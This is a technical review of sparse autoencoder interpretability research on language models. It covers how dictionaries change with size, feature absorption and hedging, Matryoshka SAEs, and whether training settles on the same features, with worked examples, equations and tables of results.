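|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%. Beyond 3,072 latents, the larger SAEs reconstructed more with almost the same number of latents active on each token.

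Of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the first. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of about 0.3 to it. On tokens where this latent fired, error was higher than on other tokens by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and 0.29 in the larger one, so the phrase is somewhat hard for both but much harder for the SAE without the latent. The share of novel latents may depend on which dictionary sizes are compared. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts it at a third when the dictionary doubles.

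Some latents would fail to match even without growth, so the 43% needs a baseline. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so growth must account for most of the 657 unmatched latents. The test would be less clear with TopK SAEs, which share fewer features across seeds on GPT-2, and perhaps even fewer as they grow.

Adding all the novel latents to the 768-latent SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% gap between the two SAEs. The other half must come from the swaps, even though many swaps slightly increased the error. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, so their main effect was to represent similar information more sparsely. Some swapped latents were also close to several latents in the smaller SAE, which simple splitting would not produce.

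### Three colours and three shapes

A small example explains those latents. Suppose a model represents a coloured shape by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. There are three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and all nine combinations are equally common. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every input. It could also have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active on every input. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly.

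Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty decides which has the lower loss. The six-latent dictionary uses two latents per input and the nine-latent dictionary uses one, so a penalty on the number of active latents is twice as large for the six-latent dictionary. An L1 penalty also favours the nine-latent dictionary. If all the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length one, the six-latent dictionary represents a blue square with two latents of value 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary represents it with a single blue-square latent, whose direction must also have length one. The activation has length √2, so this latent takes the value √2 and the L1 penalty is about 1.41. The nine-latent dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though colour and shape are independent and the combinations carry no extra information.

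Dictionary size matters because combinations need more latents than separate colours and shapes do. A dictionary of six combinations would have no latent for three of the nine inputs. Unless the sparsity penalty were large, the resulting reconstruction error would outweigh the gain in sparsity, so separate latents would give the lower loss. The number of latents needed for combinations also rises quickly. Three properties with ten values each need 30 separate latents but 1,000 combined ones. A growing dictionary therefore has room for more combinations, and common ones are the most useful because each use reduces the number of active latents.

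"Blue" also splits, since the larger dictionary replaces it with "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". "Square" splits at the same time, and "blue square" belongs to both splits, so this looks like feature splitting only to someone who considers "blue" alone. The many latents for "the" could be similar, each combining a token with a context as "blue square" combines a colour with a shape.

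Sorting latents by cosine can also mislabel combinations as novel. In the example, the blue-square direction has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", just above the 0.7 threshold for a reconstruction latent. A combination of three perpendicular directions of equal length would have a cosine of only 0.577 with each, so it would be classed as novel even though it adds nothing. Latents below 0.7 did tend to improve the reconstruction in GPT-2, so most of the 657 probably capture something new, but some may be combinations of three or more parts.

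### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain combined features, it should be possible to split them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a language model's activations. It rebuilds each decoder direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. A meta-SAE with only six meta-latents could split the nine coloured-shape directions into three colours and three shapes, using one colour and one shape for each direction.

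They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of their second-largest GPT-2 SAE. It used an average of four meta-latents for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

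Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions are informative in general by giving GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to choose the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. Their directions had high cosine similarity with those of the 3,072-latent SAE, which was trained on GPT-2's activations and is close to the meta-SAE in size. When they replaced every meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in the larger SAE are approximately sums of directions that a smaller SAE finds.

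The evidence that these sums are complete is weaker. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which leaves nearly half of the variation between latents unexplained. Four general properties would not distinguish Einstein from every other famous German-born physicist, and the unexplained part may contain whatever is specific to him. A close geometrical fit also does not show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from "scientist" and "Germany". The directions might be close because the model makes similar predictions after mentions of Einstein and of other scientists. Meta-latents may not be atomic either, because they too depend on a sparsity constraint and a choice of dictionary size.

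### What growth does to completeness and atomicity

New content in a larger dictionary means that the smaller one was incomplete. The "make sure" latent shows that the 768-latent SAE lacked something that GPT-2 represents. Leask and colleagues found novel latents at every doubling they stitched, up to 12,288 latents, and also between Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. A feature's absence from any of the smaller dictionaries was therefore poor evidence that the model lacked it.

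Finer division mostly affects whether latents are atomic. If "base64" divides into letters, digits and encoded text, the latent in the smaller dictionary was not atomic, but the latents in the larger one might be. This is compatible with the conjecture that dictionaries approach an idealised set as they grow. Bricken and colleagues took it as a reason to worry less about choosing the correct size, since a smaller dictionary would still be a usable summary.

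Composition is harder to reconcile with that conjecture because it makes the larger dictionary less atomic than the smaller one. It can also make a dictionary less complete as a list of features, even when reconstruction is perfect. The dictionary of nine coloured shapes has no entry for "blue", so a researcher who wanted to find everything blue would have to notice that three latents share a component. Explained variance is 100% for both dictionaries, so it can't be used to detect the missing entry.

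Splitting is weak evidence about how the language model organises its concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that it does not show that networks lack hierarchies, because dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". In the base64 case, suppose that the model has a general base64 direction and adds one of three subtype directions to it on each token. A dictionary with a separate latent for each direction needs four latents, with two active at a time. Three latents that each combine the general direction with one subtype reconstruct the same activations with one active at a time. The split dictionary is smaller and sparser, so it has the lower loss even when the hierarchy in the model is real.

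### Where the extra latents go

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat growth as a problem of allocation. An SAE has $N$ latents to divide among the features in the data. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and an SAE that gives it $n_i$ latents incurs a loss $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. The best allocation minimises

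$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent captures it and a second adds nothing. The best use of $N$ latents is then to give one to each of the $N$ most common features, so a larger dictionary adds new features in order of frequency. Under this assumption, growing the dictionary brings it closer to including every feature, although it would have to be very large to include a very rare one.

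Some features have a continuous range of values. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold, and they trained L1 SAEs on points from a simple circle to see how many latents it could take up. The loss kept falling until they had added dozens of latents, because each one could cover a shorter arc and fewer had to fire at once. They call this tiling, and it resembles feature splitting except that the feature has no natural pieces to split into.

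Tiling can use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, tiling continues to pay off on common features, and the number found grows only as

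$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to keep the number of features found far below the number of latents. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

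Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs. Their best evidence against it comes from more realistic synthetic data, in which the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be stronger or weaker. On this data, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many latents that point in almost the same direction, but they did not find many in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined.

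Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less helpful. They put it between 0.5 and 0.7 because firing frequencies in two Gemma Scope SAEs fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But the slope in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, and the model requires it to be positive. The model also assumes that each latent represents only one feature, so it excludes composition, which would use up still more latents without capturing any new features.

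### Is there a right size?

If a dictionary could be complete at some size, one might expect its reconstruction error to approach zero as it grew. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a fit by Engels and colleagues for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of $m$ latents is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

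This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation and holds only for the type of SAE in the fit, so it does not prove that the remainder cannot be explained. Engels and colleagues suggest that activations may include a dense component that no small set of latents can represent. They also found that larger dictionaries had high errors in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary alone is unlikely to make those contexts easy.

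A toy experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives some support to the idea of a natural limit on the number of features. It used networks of 64 neurons trained on three simple logical tasks, so the number of meaningful features was limited. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew to 1,024 latents. With a weak penalty, it kept rising at every size tested, and the paper attributes the excess to spurious splitting. A very strong penalty suppressed the features altogether.

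This result can hold alongside the coloured shapes example, even though pressure for sparsity creates the extra latents there. A weak penalty does little to stop several latents from jointly representing one feature, while a stronger one can still favour latents that represent combinations of features. The number of learned features therefore depends on the sparsity setting as well as the dictionary size. The toy result is also hard to extend to language, where nobody knows how many meaningful features there are, or whether the number is limited in any useful sense.

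Researchers can also choose a dictionary size by its performance on a particular task. Leask and colleagues tested how well a classifier could do with only one latent on tasks such as predicting the sentiment of Amazon reviews or the language of a text. The best size varied between datasets. In a second test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether a classifier for that concept got worse while classifiers for other concepts did not. Scores on this test generally fell as dictionaries grew, though not at every step. But in an experiment on board-game models by Karvonen and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also review, dictionaries with 8,192 latents captured known facts about the board better than those with 4,096, although the usual measures that need no labels did not distinguish between them.

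Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is practical when a researcher has labelled examples of the property of interest, but it doesn't help much in a search for features that nobody has thought of, because the researcher then has no way to test which SAE has learned them.

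## Why does a general feature fail to fire on some of its own cases?

As a dictionary grows, a general latent can remain but stop firing on cases that a narrower latent also covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In their main example, a latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short", because the dictionary also has a latent for "short". The narrower latent supplies the information that the word begins with S, so the reconstruction is no worse. A researcher who reads the passages on which the S latent fires will see only words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect an exception.

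### The first-letter test

Finding these silent cases requires a concept whose correct label is known for every token. First letters are convenient because anyone can check them and Gemma 2 2B is good at naming them. Chanin and colleagues showed the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. The S probe's direction served as the reference for "starts with S".

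For each letter, they then took the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder vector was closest to the probe. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases on which it fires). No SAE did as well as the probes. In very sparse SAEs, the letter latents seldom fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed few right words but fired on many wrong ones.

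The "short" example comes from an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on an average token. Its S latent fired on most words beginning with S (F1 of 0.81). It did not fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word ("short", "SHORT") did. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

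Chanin and colleagues also checked whether the model used this information. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the logit of the correct letter fell relative to the average logit of the other letters. On "short", zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe direction from that latent before zeroing it, the effect disappeared. So the model represents that "short" begins with S, but in this SAE the information is in a latent that most people would label "short".

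### Why silence lowers the loss

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for whatever is specific to "short". Suppose both have length one and are perpendicular. The activation is $f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on any other word starting with S.

As with the blue square in the example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs "short" exactly, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. Now keep the first decoder direction at $f_1$, but change the second to $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. The encoder that goes with it is

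$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - f_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,f_2\cdot x\big)$$

On other words beginning with S, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the reconstruction is $f_1$, as before. On "short", the two parts of the first encoder cancel and $z_1 = 0$, while $z_2 = \sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is $\sqrt{2}\,(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2} = f_1+f_2$, which is still exact. But L0 has fallen to 1 and the L1 penalty to 1.41. (The proof in *A is for Absorption* lets the merged decoder direction have length √2, in which case the penalty falls to 1.)

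The saving is the same as for the blue square, but here the general latent still exists and fires on most of its cases, so it looks intact.

Training can reach this solution gradually. If the first encoder is $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the second decoder direction is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, rescaled to length one, the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The L1 penalty on "short" is

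$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Gradient descent has a downhill slope all the way to full absorption. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the silence of the S latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent that can reduce the error.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the general latent stopped firing on cases where both were present, and the specific latent combined both features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected. A BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve features showed the same pattern.

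Absorption can also be partial. If the strength of the general feature varies, a merged latent with a fixed direction cannot match those changes, and the general latent fires weakly as a correction. In one toy experiment, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of the usual 1.00 on a case where both features occurred, and did not fire at all when the general feature was at three quarters of its normal strength. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired at only 0.67 on cases with both features.

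The general feature's failures to fire are therefore systematic rather than random. The loss encourages them in the specific cases that have their own latents, and they can recur every time the word appears. Training from another seed does not change this incentive.

### How common is absorption?

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in three steps. They first found the main latents for each letter with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that uses only the $k$ most useful latents. They counted an additional latent as a main one if adding it to the probe raised F1 by more than 0.03. This kept ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption. For example, one SAE had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, and a probe with both did much better than a probe with one.

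Next they collected the words that the full linear probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents were silent. On these words they estimated the effect of zeroing each active latent. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

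"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher for SAEs with about 65,000 latents than for those with 16,000, and higher for sparser SAEs. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers, and the first-letter features most affected varied widely from one SAE to another. L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B also showed absorption, as did TopK SAEs for the Llama model.

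These 2024 rates are probably too low because they leave out cases where the general latent fires weakly and cases where several specific latents share the missing direction. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first-letter information to a later token, so zeroing a latent at the original word has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, addressed these limits. They dropped the zeroing step and measured how much of the probe direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. For a word that the probe classifies correctly and the main latents do not fully account for, the score is

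$$\frac{\text{contribution of absorbing latents}}{\text{contribution of absorbing latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

In some SAEs, most of the absorption that the new measure detected was partial or shared, so the original measure would have missed it. But with the published settings, the new measure counts any active latent that adds even slightly to the probe direction as absorbing, so some of the score may reflect incidental overlap. Scores from the two measures are not comparable.

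The trends are nevertheless consistent. Across more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries and less at higher L0. In Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to prevent absorption, it increased only slightly with dictionary size. L1 SAEs with a plain ReLU had the most absorption.

Nearly all of these measurements concern spelling, because it has clear labels and many specific cases of each general category. The derivation applies equally to "harmful request" and a specific kind of harmful request, but we can't infer the rate for that pair from the rate for first letters.

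### What a latent's top examples leave out

Passages on which a latent fires do not show which cases it misses, and automatic explanation scores are of limited help in finding them. In SAEBench, the language model that judges an explanation sees 14 passages for each latent, four from text on which the latent fires and ten chosen at random. A missed case can affect the score only if it is among the ten random passages, which is unlikely for an uncommon concept.

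Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for misses directly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fires, but no description of the latent, and asked for ten similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of those tested had high sensitivity, but a high explanation score did not guarantee it. Of 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. The correlation between explanation score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

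The misses seem to be mostly genuine, rather than a result of GPT-4.1-mini writing unsuitable passages. Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent to be "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

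Average sensitivity fell with dictionary size, from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven types of SAE from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, and tended to rise with L0. Absorption would produce both trends, but the test does not show why a feature failed to fire.

A high score has two limitations. Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or stopped firing on shortened passages. This removed about half of the latents in the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% in the largest. Ten passages are also too few to reliably find a small gap. A latent that misses 5% of its cases would still get a perfect score about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and if the missed cases are all occurrences of one word, the generated passages may never contain it.

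### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

Absorption requires a latent for the specific case, so a smaller dictionary may avoid it, but smaller dictionaries can introduce a different error that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they found that when a dictionary has a latent for one feature but none for a second feature correlated with it, the latent's direction includes part of the second feature.

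Squared error is the cause. Take a dictionary with a single latent that uses the same vector as encoder and decoder. Suppose the general feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on 10%. If the latent's direction is tilted from $f_1$ towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$, the average squared error is

$$0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent matches $f_1$ exactly and the error is 0.10. The error is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. The tilted latent is slightly wrong whenever $f_1$ occurs alone, but it recovers enough of $f_2$ on the other inputs to reduce the overall error. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, so the tilt never makes the latent fire more often.

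Negatively correlated features cause the same problem in reverse, tilting the latent away from the missing feature. If the features are positively correlated but either can occur alone, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A general latent is silent on some of its cases | A latent's direction includes part of another feature |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
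| Latents present | Both features have one | Only one feature has one |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, at least nearly | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the group added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. As a control, they trained the original for equally long without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones by more than chance would produce. On Gemma 2 2B, they did so at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, so no size in this range avoids hedging. The shift was much smaller above 4,096 latents, but larger dictionaries have more absorption.

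The number of active latents (L0) can also be wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, although it is usually treated as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. An SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction if L0 is too low, and finds other solutions that also mix features if L0 is too high. They propose a label-free measure for finding the correct L0. It identified the correct value in toy models, and in language models it gave about the same L0 at which small sets of latents work best as classifiers. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

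This complicates the evidence from comparing seeds. Dictionaries trained from different seeds agree more when fewer latents are active, but if sparser dictionaries also mix more features, two runs can agree closely on directions that are mixtures. High agreement therefore shows that the training procedure is reproducible, but doesn't establish that each direction represents a single feature.

There may also be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary. In the first-letter experiments, rare letters such as Z had their best F1 at the lowest L0, while the best value for other letters was around 30 to 50. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best value depended on the test, and suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. On some of their tests of whether latents keep concepts separate, the best values were above 400.

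### Matryoshka SAEs

The most developed remedy changes the loss so that general latents have to work without the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from nested Russian dolls, orders its latents and reconstructs each activation several times, using only the first $m$ latents each time. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

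where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In the main experiment in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, $M$ contained five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536, and BatchTopK kept the code sparse.

Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 latents and the "short" latent is not. The smallest reconstruction then can't use the "short" latent. On the word "short", its squared error is 2 if the S latent doesn't fire, since both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are missing, and 1 if it does, since only $f_2$ is missing. Not firing now increases the error every time the word appears. If the S latent fires, the later "short" latent only has to add $f_2$.

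For a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had specific latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on both.

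On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the gains and costs were as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

Matryoshka SAEs removed nine tenths of the measured absorption while losing only two percentage points of explained variance. At higher L0, putting their reconstructions back into the model also gave about the same next-token loss as using those of the other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight tests at typical sparsity levels, though often not above an L0 of 200. The two papers share authors, so this confirmation is only partly independent. The advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

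Hedging may be the larger problem. The smallest reconstruction in a Matryoshka SAE acts as a narrow SAE, and ordinary SAEs with around 2,048 latents hedged heavily. An S latent that has to account for "short" alone will do better if its direction tilts towards $f_2$. Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs. Weighting the nested reconstructions differently in the loss balanced the two errors better but eliminated neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that Matryoshka training does not fully solve these problems, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy among latents.

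Researchers could also leave training unchanged and look for absorption afterwards. When absorption occurred in the toy models, the general latent's encoder had a negative component along the specific feature, but its decoder did not. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for this mismatch, but caution that it may have other causes. For a concept with labelled examples, researchers can more simply use a linear probe to find the cases the latent misses.

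## Why does training not settle on one dictionary?

An SAE is identifiable if the data and the training objective allow only one solution, up to the order and scale of its latents. Otherwise, several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, and the seed determines which one training finds. Even when an SAE is identifiable, different runs can still produce different dictionaries because training stops before it reaches the best one.

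Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss function. It is not convex, so it has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. They suspect that TopK makes the instability worse, because a tiny change in an activation can swap one active latent for another.

Non-convexity alone cannot explain why the optima contain different features. The loss would be non-convex even if every run found the same features, because shuffling a dictionary's latents gives an equally good dictionary, while averaging the original and shuffled versions usually gives a much worse one. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected more overlap in features than they found.

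### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows how the same activation can have two sparse codes. Take three latents whose decoder directions have length one and lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The first and third dictionary vectors add up to the second, $d_1 + d_3 = d_2$. An activation equal to $d_2$ therefore has the code (0, 1, 0), with only the second latent active, and also the code (1, 0, 1), with the first and third active.

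A preference for fewer active latents settles that case, but it doesn't settle the activation $d_1 + d_2$, which also equals $2d_1 + d_3$. The two codes, (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), both have two active latents, so a TopK constraint with $k = 2$ favors neither. An L1 penalty favors the first, because its values add up to 2 rather than 3. This may partly explain why L1 SAEs were more reproducible than TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

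The directions themselves can also differ between seeds. Every activation between 0 and 120 degrees is a nonnegative combination of $d_1$ and $d_3$ alone, so with $k = 2$ the middle direction could be at 10 degrees instead of 60 and reconstruction would still be perfect. If one seed put it at 60 degrees and another at 10, the latent at 60 degrees would have no match with cosine similarity above 0.7 in the second dictionary.

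### The spark condition and the uniqueness theorem

Song and colleagues state a condition that rules out this ambiguity. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never produce the same activation:

$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{whenever } \|f\|_0 \le k \text{ and } \|f'\|_0 \le k$$

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can be linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The condition above is equivalent to $\text{spark}(A) > 2k$. If two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries each give the same activation, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the directions at those entries are linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark is greater than $2k$. In the example, any two directions are independent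 but all three are not, so the spark is 3. Codes are therefore unique for $k = 1$, since 3 is more than 2, but not for $k = 2$.

Unique codes for a known dictionary do not yet make the dictionary unique. For that, Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). For dictionaries of $m$ latents, it says that there is a set of

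$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

$k$-sparse codes with a useful property. Suppose $A$ turns these codes into activations, and another dictionary $A'$ reproduces the same activations exactly, using $k$-sparse codes of its own. If both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, then

$$A' = A P D$$

where $P$ only reorders the latents and $D$ only rescales them. Two training runs that met these conditions would have to find the same features.

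The spark condition is the easiest of the requirements to meet. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, which allows $k$ up to 384. But the condition only excludes exact dependence. When directions are nearly dependent, two very different codes produce almost the same activation, and a small reconstruction error is enough to hide the difference.

Real activations do worse on the other demands:

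- **Exact sparsity.** A TopK SAE guarantees that its own codes have at most $k$ active latents. The theorem needs the activations to be sums of at most $k$ true features, and nobody knows whether they are.
- **Perfect reconstruction.** On GPT-2, the most accurate TopK SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues compared still left about 10% of the variance unexplained.
- **Varied data.** For 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, which Song and colleagues used on Pythia-160M, the formula gives about $10^{133}$ codes. They trained on 500 million tokens.

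The last of these is the least worrying, because the formula gives a sufficient number of codes and far fewer may be enough. Imperfect reconstruction is more serious, because the theorem covers only exact solutions.

Song and colleagues argue that training encourages the spark condition, because the encoder learns to recover a code from the activation that code produces. Perfect reconstruction would guarantee this recovery for codes the encoder already uses, but their proof requires it for every possible $k$-sparse code. The theorem therefore shows that consistent features are possible even with more latents than dimensions, but not that an SAE trained on a language model will have them.

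### Tests with a known answer

Synthetic data lets researchers compare a learned dictionary with the true one. Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and made 50,000 data points, each a sum of three directions with random Gaussian weights. The theorem's formula requires 940,800 data points. They then matched the learned directions one-to-one with the true ones and averaged the absolute cosines. A TopK SAE with the correct $k$ scored 0.97 and a standard L1 SAE scored 0.63. Random directions would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the standard SAE had recovered very little.

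Part of this gap may come from how the encoders handle negative values rather than from sparsity. Gaussian weights are negative half the time, and a ReLU latent cannot be negative. Song and colleagues' proof assumes a TopK encoder that keeps signs. If their experiment used the same encoder, TopK would have had a large advantage. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions. Two runs of an ordinary TopK SAE, which allows only nonnegative values, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.61. Allowing negative values raised it to 0.94.

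In Song and colleagues' first test, the dictionary also had exactly the right size. They went on to vary this, with eight true features active at a time:

| True features | Latents | Match with the truth | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, an SAE finds nearly all the features, but different runs use the spare latents differently. The first score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only the 80 latents that match best. With a tenth as many latents as features, the SAE has to leave out most features or mix them together. Song and colleagues think SAEs for language models have the same shortage, because a model represents far more concepts than a dictionary has latents. One dictionary can also be too small for rare concepts and too large for common ones.

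### Unstable latents share a region

If redundancy like that in the plane example causes instability, the unstable latents should spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs using effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. The unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions, and the stable ones 80–81%. Some of the difference could come from set size, because there are about five times as many stable latents and a larger set tends to spread over more dimensions.

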